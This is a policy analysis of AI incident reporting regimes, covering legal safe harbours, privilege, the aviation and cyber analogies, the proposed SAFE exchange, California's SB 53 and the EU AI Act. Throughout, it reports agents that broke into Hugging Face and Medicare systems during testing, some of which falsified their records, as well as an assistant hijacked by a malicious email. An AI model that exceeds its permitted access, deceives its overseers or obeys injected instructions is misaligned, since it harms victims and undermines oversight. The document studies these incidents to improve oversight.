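Hoefer argues that an account of what failed in an AI incident, and what engineers knew at the time, could help a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor as much as it helps anyone trying to prevent the next incident. Suppose the retailer's report on its leaking assistant shows that an engineer warned in January that the assistant could read every order, and that a manager postponed the fix until after the spring sale. Another retailer would use the report to check what its own assistant can reach, and a customer's lawyer would use it as evidence that the company knew about the danger and did nothing.

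Companies therefore ask for legal protection for their reports, but "protection" can mean quite different things:

- Confidentiality: whoever receives the report may not pass it on, or must remove the names first.
- A ban on use: a court or regulator may not use the report against the company, but can prove the same facts from other evidence.
- Immunity: the company escapes a penalty or a claim for damages over the incident itself.

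Suppose the leak cost 2,000 customers an average of $300 each, or $600,000 in total. If the report is only confidential, they can still sue, and a court may order the retailer to hand over the report. If the report can't be used as evidence, their case is harder to prove, though they can still demand the assistant's logs and question the engineer. If the retailer is immune from damages, the customers bear the whole $600,000.

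### The companies' case and the victims' case

The Frontier Model Forum argues that companies share less when they fear penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage, and when they are unsure what they may legally share. It wants clearer rules and protections. On this view, a company without protection would probably share a vague report or none, so victims lose little by giving up the right to use a protected report in court.

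Legal protection alone may not persuade a company to publish a report. In the earlier example, publishing cost the retailer $4 million and brought it $1 million in benefits. If $1.5 million of the cost came from lawsuits, complete immunity would cut the net loss from $3 million to $1.5 million, so the retailer would still not publish. Confidentiality could help more because it would also prevent much of the lost business.

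Victims object most strongly to immunity. They would bear the losses from someone else's mistake, and a company that could escape liability by filing a report would have less reason to spend money on security. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a related case for liability for severe harms, "with no blanket safe harbor", as the backstop in a proposed framework that would let the government test new models but not block their release.

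Victims also want explanations. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the department in early October, and the police complained about the roughly two-month delay. To judge the delay, the department would need to know why Anthropic's monitoring missed the tip for so long. A confidential report might explain this to other AI companies but not to the police.

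In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) reviewed reporting in nine US industries and found that a single system seldom serves both learning and accountability, because the two goals tend to require opposite rules. A company will not volunteer its mistakes to an agency that may fine it for them. Wei and Heim suggest that governments may need separate systems, one that collects lessons without punishing anyone and another that can lead to audits and penalties.

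### Investigations that leave no written report

Fear of lawsuits also affects what a company writes down for itself. In the United States, attorney-client privilege keeps communications with a lawyer about legal advice out of court, and it can extend to consultants the lawyer hires to help give that advice. Work-product immunity protects material a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit. Companies therefore often have their lawyers hire and direct the technical investigators after a breach. The security company CrowdStrike reported that outside lawyers directed 49% of its investigations in 2020.

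*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) examined how legal privilege affects investigations, using 69 interviews from 2020 to 2022 with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups".

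Several lawyers said they had become more cautious after court decisions in 2020, including one that ordered the bank Capital One to hand over its investigators' report. One lawyer said about three quarters of their cases had produced a written report before the Capital One decision, and at least three quarters now did not.

When lawyers allow a report, they help write it. One told investigators to use "no adjectives, no adverbs". An investigator recalled spending two or three days arguing over whether the report could call a server vulnerable. Some lawyers also keep recommendations out of the report, because if investigators list nine repairs and the company makes only three, a victim of the next breach can cite the other six against it.

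The written record is therefore likely to be misleading as well as incomplete. Lawyers were more willing to allow a report when the company had good defences, and less willing when it had been careless or expected a lawsuit. One allowed a full report only when nobody had lost personal information and no one outside the company was likely to ask for the report. Anyone who studied only the surviving reports would underestimate how many companies had been negligent.

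Lawyers also limit who learns the findings. They often refuse to give written material to insurers, regulators and the police, because sharing it could waive the privilege. Insurers then cannot tell which defences work, and regulators find it harder to investigate. Some lawyers restrict what investigators may tell the company's own staff, or choose a security firm that doesn't know the company's network. The engineers who must repair the system may get only an oral briefing or a few slides.

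A rich company can avoid part of this problem by paying for two investigations. An article in The Circuit Rider describes three cases in which courts upheld the privilege because a separate consultant worked only for the lawyers and did not share findings with the company's response team. In the best-known case, involving the retailer Target, other investigators carried out the ordinary investigation. A small deployer that can afford only one team has to choose between writing a thorough report and having a better chance of keeping its findings secret.

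Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from interviews how common these practices are. They also did not interview companies' own general counsels, some of whom might have described commissioning reports against outside lawyers' advice. But the lawyers they interviewed had little reason to invent practices that make lawyers look bad, and the investigators described the same practices.

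The interviews concerned ordinary breaches, but the same habits could do more damage after an AI incident. Investigators often cannot reproduce a language model's failure later, so a finding that nobody wrote down may be lost for good.

Schwarcz and colleagues propose separating the investigation from the evidence that victims and regulators need. Material from an incident response would be confidential whether or not a lawyer was involved, and the law would limit the use of later repairs as evidence against the company. In return, the company would have to disclose specific forensic evidence and analysis. The retailer's engineers could then debate the cause freely in writing, while customers received the logs, the dates and the assistant's access rights. It would be difficult to decide what must be disclosed. The engineer's warning in January shows what the retailer knew, but the retailer's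 lawyers would probably try to classify it as confidential analysis.

### Employees who report a problem

Companies depend on employees to tell them about incidents. Wei and Heim report that fear of being identified and punished is a main reason individuals do not file reports. The fear persists even in anonymous systems. If the law requires a company to pass on reports with names attached, this fear can also reduce reporting inside the company. An authority rarely needs those names to learn how an AI system failed, so the company could usually remove them first.

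Some protections against retaliation already exist. METR's *Safety Security Framework*, a sample policy for AI developers, lists non-retaliation protections next to its section on serious incidents. California's SB 53 bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing covered employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to a manager, the state's attorney general or a federal authority. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The law covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team, or anyone at the retailer, would have to rely on more general employment law. The EU's AI Act applies EU whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the Act, which may not help someone reporting an embarrassing but lawful near miss.

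Legal privilege makes it harder to judge what an employee may disclose. Privilege does not cover the facts of an incident, but an employee who gives a regulator a lawyer's memo about it may be disclosing something the company has a right to keep secret. Few engineers will know the difference, so a company that wants honest reports should explain it before an incident happens.

Protecting employees can also make a company report sooner. If a safe harbour covers only companies that report before the authority hears from someone else, managers who know their staff are free to speak have a reason to report quickly.

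### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

The usual model for protected reporting is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which pilots, air traffic controllers and others report mistakes and hazards. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aviation, but the space agency NASA runs the reporting system. NASA cannot punish anyone and removes identifying details from the reports. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975, according to Wei and Heim, and some contained safety information that no other source had.

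Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes reporting his own mistake to NASA in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*. Another radio call drowned out part of an air traffic controller's instruction, and Accascina misheard an order to stay out of restricted airspace as permission to enter. He briefly flew in. NASA kept his name confidential, and he received limited immunity because he reported the mistake promptly.

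The FAA gives pilots who report their own violations limited immunity. It can still find that a pilot broke a regulation, but it imposes no fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent, the pilot reported it within ten days, and the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. The immunity does not cover accidents, crimes or cases that cast doubt on a pilot's competence. It also protects pilots only from FAA penalties, so it does not stop an injured passenger from suing.

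The closest equivalent to Accascina in AI is a near miss, such as a retailer's assistant obeying a malicious email in a test without sending out any records. A leak of 2,000 customers' records would be closer to an aviation accident, which the immunity does not cover. The aviation system therefore offers little support for giving companies immunity after they have harmed someone.

It also protects people more than companies. Airlines have a separate programme, in which the FAA can forgo a fine for an inadvertent violation. The airline must disclose the violation before the agency finds out, and must make a lasting repair. An AI regulator could copy this rule more directly.

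Aviation accidents go to another body, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates them but cannot punish anyone. US law bars the Board's conclusions about the cause from lawsuits for damages but allows the use of its investigators' factual findings. Schwarcz and colleagues propose a similar rule for cyber incidents, and the aviation example suggests that courts can work with the distinction between facts and analysis. In a typical AI incident, however, the company itself would establish the facts, rather than outside investigators like the Board's.

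Pilots also have a reason to report mistakes that AI companies often don't, which is that the FAA may already know about the mistake from radar or an air traffic controller. Suppose a suspension would cost a pilot $10,000 and there is a 50% chance that the FAA will find out without a report. Filing a report that prevents the suspension is then worth $5,000 on average. If the chance were 2%, it would be worth $200. In a comment on Accascina's article, Justin Philip Flores argues that AI incidents are far less visible, since the public usually learns of one only when a provider chooses to disclose it. A safe harbour for AI companies would therefore attract more reports of incidents that outsiders can detect, such as an agent breaking into another company, than of leaks that outsiders are unlikely to notice.

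NASA also runs a similar system for American railways, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies had joined by 2022, and some of those withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that a system for AI would do better, because AI developers compete fiercely and are reluctant to disclose technical details, their employees have almost no unions to help run a programme, and their products cause harm in many different industries. The friendly relationship between regulator and industry that helped in aviation could also make an AI regulator too lenient.

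### Threat sharing under the 2015 Act

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies rather than individuals. It lets them share "cyber threat indicators", such as the address an attack came from or a method of getting past a defence, with the US government and with each other. They must first remove personal information unrelated to the threat. According to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026*, the protections cover liability, public disclosure, legal privilege and regulators' use of the information.

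The Act limits a company's liability for sharing information about an incident, but not for the incident itself. If the retailer sent the government the email that hijacked its assistant, customers could not sue it for sharing the email, but they could still sue over the leak. The email would probably count as a threat indicator, but an explanation of why managers postponed the fix probably would not, because nobody needs it to recognise the attack. The Act is therefore better suited to warnings about attackers than to accounts of a company's own mistakes, and it fits control incidents poorly for the same reason.

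The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 expired on 30 September 2025, and in November Congress revived it until 30 January 2026. President Trump signed another extension on 3 February, which applied retroactively from the original expiry, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. That extension ran only to 30 September 2026, so a company that wants to rely on the Act when sharing information after that date first needs to check that Congress renewed it again.

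The six-week lapse in 2025 was a small test of how much the protections matter. Data Protection Report's *CISA 2015 is reauthorized until January 2026* (2025) found that sharing continued, although companies had to reassess the legal risks. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* had warned that private exchanges, and even the market for security services, might collapse without the Act. The lapse was too short to settle the question. Contracts and habits may have kept the exchanges going, and many companies probably expected Congress to restore the Act.

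The protections also did not guarantee much sharing while they were in force. The inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security reported in 2024 that the number of indicators shared through the government's automated system had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022, although the legal protections had not changed. Officials attributed the drop to one large federal contributor that stopped sending data, so the figure is a poor measure of companies' willingness to share. It does show that a system can depend heavily on a single participant, and that a count of indicators is weak evidence of whether anyone learned something useful.

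### Proposals for AI

In 2024, IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggested that regulation could shield developers from liability arising from their participation in a reporting scheme. For a voluntary scheme, it suggested a kind of bond, in which a developer might deposit $10 million, for example, and get $2 million back after each year of honest participation. The bond would give the developer a financial reason to report without taking anything away from victims, though someone would have to detect any incidents it hid.

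In September 2026, GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara, recommended testing safe harbours for candid, early reports, alongside wider reporting duties. Testing them first makes sense because nobody knows how many more reports AI companies would file in return for protection. The authority would need strict definitions of "early" and "candid". For example, a safe harbour that covered OpenAI's first email about the Medicare break-in would have rewarded a late and inaccurate report.

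Other proposals would create a body to receive reports. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, led by the Department of Homeland Security. Such centres already exist in finance, energy and healthcare. Gekker and colleagues want a dedicated organisation of this kind for AI developers, major deployers and the government, with different levels of access for different participants. Members would pay fees and might have to contribute reports to receive them. Gekker and colleagues also recommend studying safe harbours.

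The Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of technology companies and other organisations, proposed the most detailed plan, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), on 4 August 2026. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites NASA's aviation system as an example and says that SAFE would focus on learning rather than blame. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat contributed to the draft. Members would have to report certain near misses as well as incidents. In *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026), an executive at the security company Suzu Labs says that near misses would be the most valuable, because nobody publishes accounts of agents that test a boundary and fail to cross it.

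Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) gives the proposed timetable. A member would notify affected organisations as soon as possible, send SAFE a confidential report within four business days, publish a preliminary account within 30 days "when appropriate", and describe its repairs within 90 days. It would also preserve the agent's prompts, actions and permissions. The member would have to report even if the agent believed it was in a simulation.

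| Proposal | Who could read the reports | Who would be left out | Legal protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI's pilot | The authority; other developers would receive the lessons | Victims, who are not promised a copy | A safe harbour for candid, early reports |
| The Action Plan's centre | US agencies and operators of critical infrastructure | Individual users and most foreign victims | No new protection |
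| The organisation proposed by Gekker and colleagues | Developers, major deployers and government, at different levels of access | Small deployers, users and affected outsiders | Possible safe harbours for reports in good faith |
| SAFE | The exchange; affected organisations would get a notice and the public a later summary | The public and non-members, for the confidential reports | None |

SAFE keeps reports confidential, as the aviation system does, but doesn't offer that system's immunity. Axios reports that SAFE has no formal safe harbour, and its organisers hope that the security industry's habit of sharing will be enough. An Nvidia executive said there had been "very little pushback", but this is weak evidence that members will share reports, because supporting a draft is easy and they have not yet had to report their own failures under it. A promise of confidentiality between members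 would not normally stop a court from ordering one of them to hand over a report.

The four-day report conflicts with the advice that Schwarcz and colleagues heard from lawyers. A member would write an account of its own failure for an outside organisation before knowing whether anyone would sue. Many lawyers would advise sending as little as the rules allow. SAFE could reduce the problem by asking first for logs, dates and configuration settings, which a court could usually obtain from the company anyway, and for explanations later.

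Membership is another weakness. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined the alliance, although models from OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in several of the best-known break-ins. Governments could take part only as "non-controlling observers". This limit may reassure companies that fear regulators, but it leaves SAFE without a neutral public body in NASA's role. Accascina notes that the proposal includes no international public institution, and worries that the founding members will decide what counts as an incident before anyone else has a say.

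Accascina suggests keeping reports confidential and making the lessons public, with exceptions that are narrow, temporary and open to review. The company involved could correct errors and point out real dangers, but could not decide alone that publication was unsafe. This would help small deployers such as the retailer, which could read the lessons without joining. It would do little for the retailer's customers, who need to know that their own records leaked and cannot learn that from an anonymous lesson. SAFE's draft separately requires members to notify customers within 72 hours of a credible data exposure, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

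## Whether the law should compel reports

A law can bind every developer, not just the members of a voluntary exchange such as SAFE. But the first AI reporting laws define reportable events so narrowly that they exclude most of the break-ins of 2026.

### Why compel reports, and why compel only some

Under a voluntary system, the company with the most to hide decides what to disclose and when. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) cites the late disclosures of the Medicare and Gemini break-ins as examples. GovAI adds that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, victims and government testers, although several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. That alone doesn't show that the laws failed, because companies' reports to regulators are usually confidential.

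A law compelling reports can also solve the free-rider problem, in which a retailer loses by publishing alone although all retailers would gain if they all shared. A company can therefore sensibly refuse to report alone but support a law that makes its rivals report too. But the gain depends on retailers reading each other's reports, so a law that sends every report to a confidential government file would burden retailers without producing most of the benefit.

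OpenAI has changed its position on whether the law should compel reports. In August 2026 it asked California to strengthen SB 53, a state AI safety law it had opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). It made the request a month after its agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI may have learned from the attack, but it also had an interest in appearing responsible, and a large company can absorb the cost of new rules more easily than a small competitor.

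The Frontier Model Forum wants narrow duties with precise definitions. Besides its concerns about premature conclusions and voluntary sharing, it argues that vague definitions lead companies to report different things, so nobody can compare their reports. It also warns that an authority may receive reports it can't act on, and wants governments to hire and prepare staff as they introduce reporting duties.

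Too many reports can overwhelm an authority, but the danger depends on how it handles them. Suppose an office can read 500 reports a year and receives 2,020, of which 20 are serious. If it reads them in random order, it will reach about five of the serious ones. If companies honestly mark the severity on a short standard form, it can read all 20 first and sample the rest. Companies would sometimes understate the severity, so the office would need to check some of the reports marked as minor.

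### What the laws require

The table covers laws written specifically for AI. California's duty has applied since January 2026.

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models whose training takes more than 10^26 computing operations | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police | No individual reports; from 2027, the legislature and governor receive an anonymised annual summary |
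| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, both from 2027 | Developers of the most advanced models | Essentially California's definition | 72 hours | State authorities | In New York, annual reports from a new state office |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations | A "serious incident" | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No duty to publish |
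| EU code of practice | Providers that have signed it | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | AI Office | No duty to publish incident reports |

The code of practice is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the AI Act. It sets exact deadlines where the Act has only a general phrase.

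California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires very little information. A report must give the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. A developer can complete the report without knowing the root cause, which addresses the Forum's worry about premature conclusions. But a developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to, so the state may never receive an explanation.

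Every developer above the computing threshold must report critical safety incidents, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million face fines, which can reach $1 million per violation. Members of the public can also report these incidents, but the Office of Emergency Services is only required to review developers' reports.

None of these rules would apply to the retailer whose assistant leaked order records, because the retailer did not train the model. Its provider would not have to report the leak either, because the leak is too small.

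### The Hugging Face attack under California law

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage.
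- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to produce such behaviour.

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the state's reporting threshold. That conclusion is consistent with the text of the law, since OpenAI lost control of its agents, but they injured nobody and there is no sign of damage approaching $1 billion.

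The rule on deception is less clear. METR's investigators found that some agents had falsified parts of their records, and the test was meant to measure hacking ability, not deception. The remaining question is whether the agents' behaviour showed a "materially increased" catastrophic risk. The law provides no way to measure this, and the developer is the first to judge it.

The rule on model weights leaves a larger security gap. If thieves copied the weights of a company's most capable model, the company would not have to report the theft itself until somebody was hurt. By then the state could do little to prevent misuse of the copy.

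SB 1047, a broader California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required companies to report incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm within 72 hours. Such incidents included a model acting autonomously in ways its user had not requested, even if nobody had been hurt. The Hugging Face attack would have fitted that definition more easily, although lawyers could still have argued about how much it increased the risk. Pho reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, thinks Newsom should have accepted the earlier one.

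An incident can fall below the reporting threshold and still lead to a lawsuit. CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, saying that its lack of safeguards had led to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's voluntary August report describes the warnings its staff missed, which makes it an obvious source for the state's lawyers. Other companies may decide to publish less as a result. Compulsory reporting would weaken the incentive to stay silent, because companies would have to create a record anyway.

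### The dispute in Europe

OpenAI notified the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Under the AI Act, a serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

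Fischer and Presta say that the attack arguably caused none of these. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The attack might qualify on fundamental-rights grounds because the agents collected passwords and keys, and fundamental rights in the EU include the protection of personal data. An incident in which an agent stole only a company's source code would be harder to fit into the definition.

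A second dispute is whether the AI Act covers an attack that began during testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development of a model before it reaches the market. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers think the Act therefore doesn't cover testing. The main model in the attack was a prototype that OpenAI said it had never meant to release, so it seems to fit the exemption well. But the exemption is based on the assumption that a test stays inside the laboratory, and this attack reached Hugging Face, which suffered the same intrusion that a released model could have caused.

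The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. On 14 October the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the office had sent companies requests for information about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. She did not name the companies, but Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identifies them as OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had found the documents insufficient. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta still thought it unclear whether OpenAI had been obliged to report the attack. The investigation can be useful either way, because the AI Office can ask how a provider contains its models without first proving that the provider broke the reporting rule.

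OpenAI formally reported one break-in under the EU's compulsory system but not another, the RubyGems incident. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that the AI Office knew about the RubyGems incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal report. OpenAI may have thought the incident was not serious enough to report, and Euractiv notes that the Act is unclear on how serious an incident must be.

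### Older laws that cover part of the gap

Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that US federal law imposes no general duty to report dangerous AI behaviour. A company that sees alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to publish it unless data leaked, investors or consumers were harmed, or a rule for its industry applies.

The SEC requires listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. The rule covers incidents that affect the company's own systems or information. It could therefore require a listed company to disclose a break-in by someone else's AI agent without requiring the agent's operator to report anything.

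All 50 US states require companies to notify people when certain types of personal information leak. These laws mostly list data such as social security and bank account numbers, so a retailer that leaked only order histories might not have to tell its customers. European shoppers have better protection, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers nearly all information about an identifiable person. The retailer would normally have 72 hours after learning of the leak to notify the data protection authority, and it would have to tell the customers without undue delay if the risk to them was high. Fraudsters who are already phoning customers about their orders are good evidence of a high risk.

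The shopper therefore gets more from an ordinary privacy law than from any of the new AI laws. Privacy law applies based on what leaked, so it doesn't matter whether a burglar, a hijacked assistant or an uninstructed agent was responsible. But it doesn't cover an agent that damages a system or steals a company's secrets without touching personal data.

Criminal law is a poor substitute for reporting. Fischer and Presta note that the main US computer crime law requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without permission, which is difficult to show when an agent acted by itself.

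### What older mandates achieved

*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) estimates that state notification laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. The states adopted these laws at different times, so the researchers could compare changes in identity theft in states that already had a law with changes in states that did not. They used complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009.

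This is modest evidence for compelling reports. In a state where breaches would have caused 10,000 identity thefts, the law prevented an estimated 610. The estimate is uncertain, and an earlier version of the study, which used fewer years of data, found no statistically significant effect. Complaints are also an imperfect measure of identity theft, because people who receive a breach notice may be more likely to notice a theft and complain, which would make a law look less effective than it is.

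The result applies better to the retailer's leak than to SB 53. Breach laws can work by warning people, who then watch their accounts, and by giving companies a reason to avoid having to send their customers an embarrassing letter. A confidential report to an emergency office does neither, so it can help only if officials act on it or pass on a warning.

Laube and Böhme modelled that kind of law in *The economics of mandatory security breach reporting to authorities* (2016). In their model, companies gain little by reporting, so the regulator audits them and penalises those that failed to report a breach. But an audit cannot distinguish a company that hid a breach from one that never noticed it. They conclude that, even if reports to authorities are quite effective at reducing losses, it may be difficult to find a penalty level at which the law does more good than harm.

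The penalty has to be large because a hidden incident may never be discovered, which is also why the retailer could save money by staying silent. If a report costs a company $500,000 and auditors discover one in ten unreported incidents, the fine has to exceed $5 million for silence to cost more than reporting on average. With California's maximum fine of $1 million, auditors would have to discover more than half of unreported incidents.

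Suppose auditors find ten unreported incidents, and in six of them the company had not noticed the incident. A fine of $5 million per incident would take $30 million from companies that did not know they had anything to report. That might encourage them to monitor their systems better, but the fines could also far exceed the cost of the incidents. If the law instead excuses ignorance, companies benefit from not looking for incidents, and a company that hid one can claim it never noticed.

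SB 53 is more lenient, because its 15-day reporting period begins when the developer discovers the incident. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in by reviewing billions of agent runs. A developer that hadn't done such a review might never have discovered the break-in, and so might never have had to report it.

### GovAI's recommendations and the Forum's objections

Most of GovAI's seven recommendations are compatible with the Forum's cautions. The clearest conflict is over near misses, which GovAI wants companies to report by law and the Forum would generally leave to voluntary sharing. Wei and Heim's working definition of an incident includes near misses, so the disagreement is partly about what a reporting system is for. Most near misses would distract an authority whose job is to respond to emergencies, but they may be the best source of information for one whose job is to find weaknesses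 before they cause harm.

A law could require developers to report actual break-ins within days and list near misses in a periodic summary. California already requires large developers to send the state a summary of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months, and this summary could include near misses. Adding them would not interrupt an urgent investigation, and officials could look for patterns across companies. The definition of a near miss would need limits, perhaps covering only cases in which an agent crossed a security boundary, or would have done so if one particular safeguard had failed.

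GovAI also wants the duty to cover training, testing and internal use. This is the most important change for control incidents, because both the Hugging Face attack and the Medicare break-in involved models that OpenAI was testing or using internally. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) recommended a compulsory system for incidents after deployment. That was a natural starting point before agents began escaping from tests, but such a system could now miss many of the worst cases.

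The Forum asks for definitions that companies can apply consistently. GovAI's broader coverage could meet this request if the trigger for a report were an observable event, such as an agent entering a system that its operator had no permission to use. Staff can usually confirm that from logs. Deciding whether the same event "materially increased" catastrophic risk is much harder, so a narrow definition can still be imprecise.

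Two of the recommendations address the problem that Laube and Böhme identified. GovAI recommends specifying which data developers must preserve and requiring more reliable ways of establishing whose agent was responsible. With those records, an auditor could often tell whether staff had seen an alert or missed the incident. OpenAI's missing logs from the Hugging Face attack suggest that voluntary record-keeping is not yet enough. Better attribution would also let victims trace an intrusion to a company without waiting for the company to report it.

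GovAI would require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Unlike the investigators OpenAI invited, an authority could choose the period it examines and the questions it asks, so it could ask why staff let the test continue. The Forum's objection to early deadlines is weak here if the first notice only starts the investigation and the explanation comes later.

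GovAI's remaining recommendations are to test safe harbours for early, candid reports and to require developers to plan repairs. Someone would check that the repairs are made and that other developers learn from the incidents. The Forum is right that a reporting duty does not by itself create the capacity to do this work. California sends its reports to an office known mainly for handling wildfires and earthquakes, which will need specialists who can judge an account of an agent's behaviour.

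In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) say that how incident information is sorted is one of the early choices that will shape California's system for years. They also want the state to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. Several contributors have since moved to organisations with a direct interest in the rules: one writer to Anthropic, another to the Office of Emergency Services, and a member of the advisory group to OpenAI.

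In March 2024 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommended a system that would combine compulsory and voluntary reporting and also accept reports from the public. Accepting public reports fits the evidence from 2026, when outsiders discovered incidents that the operators had missed or had not connected to their own agents.

### Laws and agreements under discussion

On 18 November 2026 California published recommendations for a stricter system. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) says the state should expand incident reporting, set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout a model's development. Under the recommendations, the state could also order the shutdown of a dangerous model. These are proposals, and the announcement does not define which additional incidents would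 have to be reported. Expanded reporting would matter more if the state had the shutdown power, because officials need to know about an emergency before they can order a shutdown in response.

Members of Congress have introduced a bill that would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor, quoted by Merken and Scarcella, calls it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". A separate Senate proposal would require companies to take reasonable precautions, known as a duty of care, and let the commerce secretary demand evidence of them. The reporting bill would give officials earlier warning, while the duty of care would give companies more reason to prevent incidents.

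For now, federal policy relies mainly on cooperation. The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA is voluntary. In September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on advanced AI, which Fischer and Presta describe as a commitment to four layers of controls and audits. If Congress creates a reporting duty, companies may not have to file twice, because SB 53 lets California accept compliance with a federal rule in place of its own, provided the federal requirements are substantially equivalent or stricter.

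Australia plans to compel AI companies to report hacks. In the Medicare case, OpenAI had recorded the break-in by 12 August and told the agency on 10 September. A 15-day limit would have required notice by 27 August, a five-day limit by 17 August and a 72-hour limit by 15 August. Any of these would have been a clear improvement, but only if the law covered break-ins that injured nobody and required companies to notify the victim. The law would also have to reach foreign companies whose agents enter Australian systems from abroad.

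The United States has also proposed a warning system between governments. On 20 September the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the US had offered China a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*). The next day, China had still not said whether it accepted (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). By 10 November Bessent was saying that both countries planned to set up a channel for rapid warnings (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*).

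Such a channel could stop one government from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack by the other. It would depend on domestic reporting, since the US government cannot warn China about an incident that an American company has not disclosed. Each government would also have a reason to withhold incidents that revealed its capabilities or weaknesses.

### Whom each rule informs

| Rule | Who learns something useful | Who may hear nothing |
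|---|---|---|
| State AI laws | State officials | Deployers, users, affected outsiders and other providers; researchers see summaries at most |
| EU AI Act and code | The AI Office and sometimes national authorities | The same groups, unless officials pass on a warning |
| SEC rule | Investors, and anyone else who reads company filings | People harmed by incidents too small to matter to investors |
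| Breach and privacy laws | People whose data leaked | Other deployers and researchers, who need to know how the attack worked |
| GovAI's recommendations | Authorities and other developers | Deployers and users, unless the lessons reach them too |
| US–China channel | The two governments | All four groups |

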